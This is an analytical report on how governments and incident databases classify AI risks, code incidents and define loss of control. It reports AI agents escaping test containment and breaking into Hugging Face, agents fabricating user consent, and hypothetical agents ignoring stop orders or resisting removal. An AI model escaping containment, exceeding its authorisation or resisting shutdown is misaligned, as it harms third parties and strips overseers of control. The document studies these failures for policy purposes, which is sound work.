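The framework is voluntary guidance that assigns safety measures to developers, service providers and users, but it does not put a particular ministry in charge of each risk. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration oversees online content and cybersecurity, the industry ministry oversees technology companies, and the police investigate crime. The Cyberspace Administration's rules on reporting cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, cover damage from both attacks and technical faults. If a stray AI agent damaged a Chinese company's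 network, the company would therefore know where to report the damage, but not who was responsible for the agent.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the first version of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. It is not a government text. The 2025 version separates misuse, accident and loss of control risks, and adds systemic risks as a fourth type. It is the closest Chinese match to the scheme common in Western policy.

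The framework's method for analysing a risk is more useful for incidents than the list. It covers the environment in which a system runs, the source of the threat and the capability that makes harm possible. Recording these separately would help an investigator distinguish what a system could do from what caused the incident. However, the technical report that accompanied the 2025 version covered seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, but not ordinary accidents. A developer who followed the framework's tests closely could learn a lot about misuse and loss of control but little about how often a badly configured agent causes damage.

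The World Internet Conference report by Qiao and colleagues, which also has no official standing, suggests that duties should reflect each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. A company that gave an agent broad access would be responsible for that access, and the model's developer would be responsible for the model. This seems fairer than holding one company responsible for everything. It would also require companies to share their logs, because an outsider can rarely tell which of the two failed.

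### The United States after the Homeland Security scheme

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The guidelines divided AI risks into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The first category is misuse, and the third roughly matches accidents.

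Many other schemes have no category for attacks on AI systems. If someone corrupts the data behind a hospital's scheduling system and patients miss treatment, a person intended the harm, but the hospital was using its AI for a proper purpose. "Misuse" describes this poorly, and "accident" would leave the attacker out of the record.

DHS had no separate category for loss of control. An agent that exceeded its orders would count as a failure of design or implementation, which directs attention to the people who built it and set its permissions. That classification works for an infrastructure company whose own agent goes wrong, but it does not help a company damaged by somebody else's agent, because none of its own AI has failed. To that company, the event would look like an attack using AI, even though there was no attacker.

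The guidelines came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Like Britain four months earlier, the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name and illustrated the new remit with dangers that mostly involve hostile people. But Britain's government told Parliament that its institute would test models "wherever they come from" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), whereas the US government specifically told CAISI to look for security flaws and hostile influence in adversaries' AI.

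*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, divides the work among agencies by subject. CAISI evaluates frontier models for national security risks, including their potential use in cyberattacks and in making weapons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, works to add AI to standards for incident response. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, adds AI to the guides that federal agencies follow after a cyber incident. The plan asks the Pentagon's research agency to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It therefore treats control as a research subject and would treat an actual incident mostly as a cybersecurity matter.

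In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on securing AI agents and listed three sources of risk: hostile data that hijacks an agent, models that someone has tampered with, and models that take harmful actions without any hostile input. The third includes an agent that pursues aims its developer did not want or exploits a loophole in its instructions. It fits the break-in that nobody ordered better than any category in the DHS scheme does. But the list appeared in a request for comments, so it did not require any agency to respond.

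A bill in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of several adverse AI incidents, including loss-of-control scenarios, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The department runs the national laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons, so it has experience with rare and very serious failures. But estimating the likelihood of an incident is different from handling one, and the forecasters would work in a different agency from the cybersecurity agency that victims would probably call. For now, developers' main reporting duties come from states such as California.

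### India's risk list and proposed database

India's electronics and information technology ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. They name six kinds of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. Only malicious use and loss of control clearly describe how an event begins; bias is an effect, and national security is what is at stake. A foreign government's deepfake campaign, for example, would be both malicious use and a threat to national security.

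"Systemic risk" has yet another meaning here: disruption to the AI supply chain from market concentration, political instability or changes in regulation. None of the six headings covers plain accidents, either. If a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the cause may have nothing to do with bias or a lack of disclosure, and the hospital can switch the chatbot off at once. Whoever files the case would have to stretch one of the headings or leave the case out.

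The guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to show which harms actually occur in India and inform later policy. They encourage organisations to report without fear of penalties. This should produce franker reports than a system built around fines, particularly about near misses, which a company can easily keep quiet. But a company with something serious to hide has little reason to take part. The lack of an accident heading would also cause more trouble in the database than in the guidelines.

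The guidelines propose an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy between ministries, advised by a committee of experts. India's AI Safety Institute would test systems and carry out research, while ministries and industry regulators would enforce the law in their own fields. CERT-In, the national cyber response agency, already handles cyber incidents. Since 2022, its rules have required organisations to report many kinds of incident within six hours, including unauthorised access to computer systems. An Indian company could report an intrusion by an AI agent to CERT-In without deciding whether the agent had acted on its own or a criminal had directed it.

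The table shows how each scheme would classify an agent that damages a third party's systems without orders while its operator can still stop it. These classifications are based on the schemes' wording, not on official rulings.

| Scheme | Nearest category | Who would deal with it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's risk registers | Non-malicious by intent, but a cyber incident by effect | Cabinet Office for crisis response, AISI for research | No lead department named for loss of control |
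| China's official framework | A risk from applying AI, or a technology risk if the model was faulty | Cyberspace Administration, as a cyber incident | No ministry in charge of the agent's conduct |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 version | Loss of control if the agent evaded oversight, otherwise accident | The developer, voluntarily | No government owner |
| US Homeland Security, 2024 | Failure in design or implementation | The agent's operator | The victim's own AI did not fail |
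| US CAISI, 2026 | Harmful action without hostile input | CAISI for standards, the cybersecurity agency for response | No duty attached to the category |
| India's guidelines | Loss of control, read broadly | CERT-In for the intrusion, the AI Safety Institute for research | No accident category if control was never lost |

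## How incident databases code the same events

Incident databases classify real events every day, which official schemes rarely have to do. Two of these databases recorded the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face very differently. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for it. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has at least eleven entries on the break-in or its aftermath, with differing accounts of the cause.

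### How the two databases find events

The OECD's monitor is built from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the majority classification replaces the event's original one, so an event with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them look like hazards. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from up to three articles. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day, and the page gives the number that remain as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another.

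The definitions behind this sorting took experts and officials more than 18 months to develop, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Because development, use and malfunction all qualify, an event can be recorded as an incident without deciding which of them led to the harm. The monitor has fields for the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, but none for cause.

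The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review the submissions and group all reports of the same event under one number. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in their survey of open problems, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The database therefore includes near misses and unproven claims.

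### One break-in, eleven entries

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* collects twelve reports on the break-in, from Hugging Face's first disclosure to an outside reconstruction in September. The editor, Daniel Atherton, keeps a dated timeline and notes which of the agents' attempts nobody has confirmed as successful. The entry lists OpenAI as the system's developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, but it has no code for cause or intent.

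The OECD's entries run from 21 July to 6 September. The earliest, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), gives the cause as a malfunction during testing. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives it as "malfunction and unauthorized use", and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) as "direct misuse and malfunction". "Misuse" can't have its usual meaning in that last entry, which describes a system acting autonomously and mentions nobody who wanted the attack. A search of the monitor's explanations for "misuse" would still return it. One of the last two entries dates the attack to 11–13 July and the other to 22 July, a day after OpenAI had admitted to it.

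A time limit partly explains the duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a story that develops over two months will keep producing new entries. But two of the entries, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), carry the same date, so the step that should merge similar summaries must also have failed to merge some duplicates.

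Other entries combine too many events. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) groups OpenAI's case with others at Meta and Anthropic. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) is inconsistent. Its summary describes a model that got out of its test environment and disrupted Hugging Face's work, but the explanation underneath is that "no harm or incident has occurred" and that a new product feature might cause harm later. The monitor classifies and summarises events in separate steps, which may explain the inconsistency.

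A more serious problem for anyone studying causes is that the monitor writes an entry's details only once, when it adds the entry, and causes often become known later. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. Between those dates, a coder could reasonably have filed the case as misuse by an unknown criminal. A human editor can correct such a record, but in the OECD's system the correction will probably appear as another entry.

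Sidhu and colleagues list how to decide when one incident ends and another begins as one of their unsolved problems. The AI Incident Database partly addresses this by grouping "variants", later cases with the same causes, harms and system, under the first report, but this helps only once somebody has established the cause.

### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD also plans to take reports directly, including from people who were involved in an incident and know more about it than newspapers report. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the questions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They began with 88 from four sources, among them the AI Incident Database and an international register of product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory: a title, a description, who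 is reporting, supporting material, severity, type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident.

That last question is the one about cause. Reporters can tick as many of these as apply:

- Direct cause: the system malfunctioned or produced a wrong output.
- Contributing factor: the system played a secondary part.
- Failure to act: the system missed something it should have caught.
- Overreliance and intentional misuse.
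- Human error by a developer, operator or user.
- Failure to comply with legal frameworks.
- Other.

Overreliance and intentional misuse share a single checkbox, though they have almost nothing in common as causes. The paper's example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool, and its example of intentional misuse is someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. An individual report may still show which one occurred, because reporters can explain themselves in a text field and a separate optional question covers wrongful use, but a count of ticked boxes won't.

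The reporting form has no box for loss of control. For the Hugging Face break-in, a reporter at OpenAI would probably tick "direct cause", because the agents did the damage. "Human error" might also fit, since it includes bad configuration and inadequate monitoring. The questions about the system's level of autonomy and whether several AI systems interacted are optional. None of the 29 questions is about whether the operator could still stop the system. The closest is an optional question about what anyone did to prevent, reduce or end the harm.

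### What counts as intentional

The AI Incident Database lets outside groups code its incidents under their own schemes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) created the first one and applied it to every incident then in the database (McGregor, 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*). Two people classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work.

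The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines a field called "probable level of intent". An incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system very likely behaved roughly as at least one person or organisation responsible for it expected. It is an "accident" if the harm very likely came from the system behaving unexpectedly, and "unclear" if the evidence is thin or contradictory. Despite its name, the field mostly records whether the system behaved as those responsible for it expected. Harm from a companion chatbot built to prolong conversations would count as "deliberate or expected" even if nobody meant to harm its users.

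Another of CSET's fields comes closer to capturing loss of control. It lists failures "within the AI system", including "assurance", which means that nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it was running. Coders applied that label to 16 of 100 incidents. They could give an incident more than one kind of failure, and an incident classed as an accident by intent could also carry the assurance label, which is better than forcing coders to choose between the two.

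Later schemes took different approaches. CSET's second version, from 2023, concentrates on harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and actual harm from potential harm. Coders had applied it to only 214 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) records a system's purpose, the techniques it used and the technical fault that caused the failure. Coders also mark each GMF label as "known" or "potential", which is sensible because they often have only press reports to go on.

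In the MIT causal taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues, *entity* is the main cause of the harm, which can be a human, an AI system or something else. *Intent* is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and *timing* is whether it happened before or after deployment. The definition of intent doesn't specify whose goal, so a coder can record an AI system as acting intentionally.

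Coders have done so quite often. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents, of which 416 are intentional. Only 281 have a human as the main cause, and 8 have something other than a human or an AI system. Even if all 289 of those were intentional, the remaining 127 intentional incidents must have an AI system as their cause:

416 − (281 + 8) = 127

The 127 incidents coded as both "AI" and "intentional" may include cases where a person misused an AI system. If a fraudster makes a fake video, a coder might name the AI system as the main cause, because it generated the video, and mark the result as intentional, because the fraudster wanted it. An agent that broke into a network in pursuit of its own aims would get the same code. Anyone using these codes to find loss of control would have to read the cases one by one.

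"Intentional" also covers more than misuse. The second part of the MIT scheme sorts incidents by subject, and its category for malicious actors and misuse contains 283 incidents. At least 133 of the 416 intentional incidents must therefore fall under other subjects.

### Fewer than nine incidents

The subject category closest to loss of control is 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The page does not list a count for 7.1, but the parent category, on system safety and failures, has 261 incidents, and 253 of them come under 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight incidents, less than 1% of the 988, for 7.1 and three other subcategories combined.

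Risk documents give this subject far more space. Slattery and colleagues found it in 48% of the documents they reviewed, and it accounted for 7% of all the risks they coded. People may write about loss of control because they fear it will happen, not because it happens often, which would explain the gap. The gap could also come from coding, since a model that has to assign a runaway agent to one subcategory can use 7.1, 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) or 4.2 (cyberattacks), and 4.2 falls under misuse. The 988 incidents probably also predate the summer of 2026, since the Hugging Face entry is number 1604.

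Category 7.1 covers what a system was trying to do, whether or not anyone could stop it, so it doesn't quite match loss of control. Category 5.2 covers people handing their decisions to machines and losing the ability to run their own lives, though its name, "loss of human agency and autonomy", sounds closer to loss of control.

### Is it 4% or half?

In CSET's sample of 100 incidents, 72 were accidents, 24 were unclear and 4 were deliberate or expected. The deliberate share depends on the unclear cases:

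- If none of them was deliberate, the share is 4 ÷ 100 = 4%.
- If all of them were, it is (4 + 24) ÷ 100 = 28%.

Leaving out the unclear cases gives 4 ÷ 76, or about 5%, but this assumes the unclear cases resemble the rest. They may not, because people who do harm on purpose tend to hide it.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs a tracker based on the AI Incident Database, reports that about half of all incidents were intentional. That share is far higher than even the 28% figure, but the two measure different things, so the gap is not evidence of a surge in AI misuse.

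| | CSET's first scheme | MIT scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 988 on the database's page, about 1,600 in the tracker |
| Coders | Two people per incident | A language model |
| Test | The system behaved as someone responsible expected | The outcome was expected from pursuing a goal |
| Intent left open | 24% | About 1% of the 988 |
| Deliberate or intentional | 4% to 28% | 42% of the 988, about half in the tracker |

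The samples differ as much as the definitions. CSET did its coding before most people had access to tools for making fake pictures and voices. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, and fake videos of politicians are rarely accidental. McGregor also warned that most submitters lived in English-speaking countries and that much of the early data came from staff of the Partnership on AI's member organisations, which helps explain why Google, Facebook and Amazon appeared so often.

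The share of unclear cases gets less scrutiny than it deserves. CSET's coders could not determine intent in 24 of 100 incidents, while the MIT scheme's "other" category, which covers unspecified intent, holds only 12 of 988. With so few unclear cases, the method used above would put the MIT share in a narrow range, between 42% and 43%. Better reporting can't explain a 20-fold difference in the share of unclear cases. The model probably assigned an intent in cases that a cautious person would have left open.

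Some of the rise is probably real. The tracker uses the same method for every year, and the share of incidents it codes as intentional has grown each year since 2021. This is much better evidence than a comparison between two schemes, though the growth could still partly reflect journalists' interest in deepfakes.

### How reliable are the codes?

Language models now do most of the coding, and they seem to be about as consistent as people, who are not very consistent. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently coded ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Eight models then coded the same incidents, and the study compared their answers with the labels the reviewers had settled on after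 discussion. On cause, every model agreed with those labels considerably more than the reviewers had originally agreed with each other.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds because the score for cause pools entity, intent and timing, and timing is nearly always the same. Of the 988 incidents on the database's page, 958 happened after deployment, so a coder who wrote "post-deployment" every time would get about a third of the marks without assessing the incidents. The sample also included only two incidents about system safety and failures, and nearly all incidents of that kind are ordinary breakdowns, so the pilot can't show whether a model would identify a loss of control.

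Other checks support the same conclusion. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks of an earlier version of the tool that its severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, found that two human annotators agreed less with each other (0.66, where 1 means identical labels) than the model did with either of them (0.76 and 0.81). That study's labels described responses, not causes, and agreement doesn't establish that a label is right, because two coders who read the same mistaken news story will both record the same mistake.

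Duplicates can distort a count more than disagreement does. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both databases for American cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests and general stories.

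Even a clean count would not measure danger, because it also depends on how many people use a system and how often they report problems. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful chatbot responses in such conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number of conversations tripled to 12 million. The rate of harm therefore fell by almost half. These figures are rough and rest largely on OpenAI's own data, but they show how incidents can increase while a product gets safer per use.

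Both databases depend heavily on the press. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents, and that people submit only some of those to the database. Mengesha and colleagues add that news-based sources favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow, diffuse harm. The press may well over-report loss of control relative to ordinary accidents, because a rogue agent is more newsworthy than a benefits system that underpays people for years.

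### Where near misses go

The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so a near miss can enter its monitor only as a hazard, the same category as stories about what might go wrong. AISI's episode with the software volunteer is much stronger evidence than a columnist's worry that agents may someday do such things, but both could be coded as hazards.

The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, and CSET's coders tried to mark them. In the sample of 100, they found 15 near misses and 41 incidents that caused harm. They could not classify the other 44, often because the sources lacked the information, so the true share of near misses could be anywhere from 15% to 59%.

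Aviation and other mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The gap probably affects misuse more than loss of control. A laboratory may publish an account of stopping an agent in time, but criminals keep their plans secret and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that the evidence didn't support any classification.

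### One standard or several?

McGregor defended having several schemes from the start, arguing that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently for good reasons. Sidhu and colleagues add that the schemes classify different things. GMF and the MIT causal taxonomy cover why something happened, while CSET's later scheme and the MIT subject categories cover what kind of harm or risk it involved. An engineer would group the Hugging Face break-in with badly contained test systems, a network defender would group it with other network intrusions, and neither would gain from giving up their own category.

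Categories also go out of date as technology changes. A scheme based on the techniques of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other", but constant revision makes it hard to compare one year with the next. The MIT scheme has already changed. Slattery and colleagues list a subcategory for risks from interacting AI agents, which the AI Incident Database's version lacks. A break-in by hundreds of coordinating agents might now go in that subcategory. Revision is less of a problem with language models because, as Mylius points out, they can recode old incidents under a new scheme.

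The case for a single standard is mostly that it would be easier to adopt early and would make incidents easier to compare. Perset and colleagues argue that aligning national reporting systems after countries have built them would be costly and inefficient. Mylius told TIME that the AI Incident Database's lack of a comprehensive structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns."

It would probably be better to standardise the facts underneath the labels than the labels themselves. If every record included who was running the system, what they had authorised, whether they could still stop it and when they found out about the incident, each group could apply its own scheme and revise the result when new evidence appeared. The OECD's form already has fields for some of this, but most are optional. If they were compulsory, reporters who didn't know the answer might guess. The form would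 therefore need to accept "unknown", and whoever published the totals would have to show the number of unknowns, as CSET did with its 24 unclear cases.

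## How much control must be lost before it counts

Suppose a delivery company's AI agent is merging duplicate customer records, and an employee notices that it is overwriting good ones. She tells it to stop, but it continues for forty minutes, until an engineer withdraws its database access and shuts it down. The company restores most of the records from a backup and puts its losses at $200,000. Nobody intended the harm, so it isn't misuse. It could be a loss of control or only an accident, depending on the definition. Published definitions differ on how hard it must be to regain control and how much harm must follow.

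Some governments plan for loss of control without publicly defining it. In February 2026 a British parliamentarian asked how the science and technology department defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan described AISI's research in reply but gave no definition, although the department's risk register included loss-of-control scenarios.

### From impossible to recover to merely unreliable

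The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has one of the stricter definitions. In its chapter on the subject, Bengio and colleagues require that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary keeps a slightly different, older wording, "no clear path to regaining control". If the only way to stop a system were to switch off a dozen large data centres, the path would be clear but extremely costly, so the case would meet only the chapter's definition.

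The word "anyone's" also rules out cases where a gang steals a model and runs it on its own machines, because the gang controls the model even if the developer can do nothing about it. The chapter covers only *active* loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour undermines control. It leaves out the *passive* kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control wears away.

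*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects several similar definitions. The Gladstone Action Plan, for example, describes a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a slightly less strict definition, which requires a failure of human oversight with "potentially catastrophic" consequences but doesn't require that recovery be impossible.

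The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a non-binding guide to the AI Act's rules for such models, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording sets no minimum for harm or difficulty of recovery, and leaves unclear whether people must lose all three abilities or only one. The word "reliably" broadens it further, since a stop command that works nine times in ten is arguably not reliable.

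The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal could be broader still. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown. The seventh is unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". If that phrase applies only to the seventh item, a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English would meet the definition, but if it applies to all seven, hardly any event so far would qualify.

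Outside government, the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* includes losses that are "localized and reversible", as long as people can't effectively direct or contain the system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, says that a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails technically qualifies as loss of control.

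The Centre for Long-Term Resilience uses a similarly low threshold in its Loss of Control Observatory. According to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, it tracks real-world incidents in which AI systems acted against their users' intentions, such as when agents fabricated a user's consent.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. They then divide events into three degrees:

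- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

Only the second and third count as loss of control. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

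To decide where deviation ends, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to price. They took their dividing line from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. All 12 scenarios were above that line. Eight were bounded, and the other four, all of which ended in extinction, were strict. An event that costs *d* dollars gets the score

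score = 100 × log₁₀(*d*) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

where $550 trillion stands for an existential catastrophe. The dividing line scores 62. The delivery company's $200,000 scores 36, which makes it a deviation.

Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, and every scenario falls on a diagonal. A costly failure that ends within an hour therefore appears at the same point on the graph as an equally costly one that nobody can stop.

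The dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary, and Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact. Their least costly scenario cost $30 billion, so a line at $10 billion would fit the literature just as well. The 2011 assessment itself used a much lower figure, $100 million, for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The lack of small scenarios is also weak evidence that the term excludes them, because Stix and colleagues searched for works about the implications of future AI progress, and people writing on that subject have little reason to describe small mishaps.

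They have a better argument about the EU Code. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and it expects systemic risks to have a "significant impact on the Union market". A shopping agent that buys something without asking has no such impact, though they accept that a literal reading of the Code would cover incidents like this, which already happen.

### Control over what, and for whom?

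Chin and colleagues object that even writers who discuss loss of control at length don't first establish what control is. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, so control in this sense is mainly about people getting what they want, and only sometimes about commanding a machine. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook, and so goes hungry.

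Whether control was lost then depends on whose goal is considered and at what level, because small goals serve larger ones. The employee at the delivery company wanted to stop the agent and couldn't for forty minutes. But the company wanted to keep delivering parcels, and if the backup worked, it may never have lost control at that level.

Chin and colleagues also set out what control requires. People must be able to set and change their goals, and the parts of their organisation must pursue compatible goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Identifying which part of the loop failed helps diagnose an incident. At the delivery company, sensing worked but intervention failed, so the company needs a better off switch. Sensing failed for three days with AISI's test agents in July 2026, which means AISI needed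 a better way to detect problems.

The complaint that definitions are missing is a little too strong. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour "in a desired way", including by adjusting or halting it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and others, uses four kinds of control from Yampolskiy's work. A system can follow orders literally, interpret them with common sense, work out what the person wants, or act without orders on what it thinks people would approve of. The paper defines loss of control as a failure of the second or third kind, so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Chin and colleagues are right, though, that "desired" leaves open whose desires count, and that a definition centred on developers leaves out the company using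 the agent.

Their own definition is too broad to serve as a category for incidents. It covers courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, even though no AI system has escaped anyone's control. It could also cover ordinary misuse. A ransomware gang may have perfect control of its agent while the victim loses control of its own files, so the event is a loss of control only for the victim. Anyone using this definition to record incidents would have to name the person and the goal every time.

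Another difficulty is that Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "reliably" to whoever sets the goal. If the delivery company had expected stop instructions to work only 95% of the time, one failure in hundreds would not show that it had lost control.

### Which definitions count the forty minutes?

The table applies each definition to the delivery company's agent. It also includes a simpler definition from Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026).

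| Definition | What people must lose | Does the event count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | All control, with recovery extremely costly or impossible | No, the engineer regained control cheaply |
| Gladstone Action Plan | Any means of containing the system's impact | No |
| Somani and colleagues | Adequate oversight, with potentially catastrophic consequences | No, though it might if the records were a hospital's |
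| Stix and colleagues | Enough control to cause roughly $1.4 billion in harm | No, it is a deviation |
| EU Code, as a systemic risk | Reliable direction, modification or shutdown, with a significant effect on the EU market | No |
| EU Code, read literally | Reliable direction, modification or shutdown | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Obedience to instructions, among other things | Yes, unless every item requires harm to humanity |
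| Uuk and co-authors | The developer's ability to reliably predict or steer the system | Unclear from one event |
| Apollo Research, 2026 | Control over the system and its impacts | Unclear, as it sets no minimum duration |
| Chin and colleagues | Someone's ability to set and reliably achieve goals | Yes for the employee if she needed stop instructions to work every time, probably not for the company |
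| Center for Humane Technology | Effective ability to direct or contain the system | Yes, as a localized and reversible case |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Behaviour in line with the user's intentions | Yes |

### The case for each threshold

Emergency planners have good reason to prefer a strict definition. Somani and colleagues treat loss of control as a specific class of event that needs its own response protocols, and a government can't convene a crisis meeting whenever an agent ignores an instruction. According to 0dev, the Loss of Control Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, about ten a day. Stix and colleagues add that "crying wolf" over minor failures could make people dismiss the serious threat as speculation.

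However, it may be impossible to tell whether an event meets a strict definition until it is over. Twenty minutes into the delivery company's problem, the employee doesn't know whether the agent will be off in another twenty minutes or has already copied itself elsewhere. If responders waited for proof that recovery will be extremely costly, they would start too late. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment when people lost it. An incident register can't use their strictest degree, human extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

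A broad definition lets a register record warning signs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) describes AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios and already a major practical challenge for safety testing. Even Stix and colleagues think some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine".

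But a small failure is only a useful warning if it could have the same cause as a large one. If the delivery agent didn't read the stop instruction until it had finished its batch of records, that would be a software fault, and it would be little evidence of whether more capable agents will resist people. If it read the instruction at once and carried on because it gave priority to finishing the job, that would be much more worrying. A broad count doesn't distinguish between these cases. The observatory's July figure was almost double June's figure of about 158, but wider use or more reporting could explain part of that increase, as with any rise in incident counts.

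The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a compromise with five warning levels. Level 0 means there are no signs of loss of control, Level 1 means signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The delivery agent would probably be at Level 2, and nobody would have to decide whether the company had lost control. But the levels depend more on where a behaviour appears than on how much control people lose, so an agent that ignores one message at work could rank above one that defeats every safeguard in a laboratory test.

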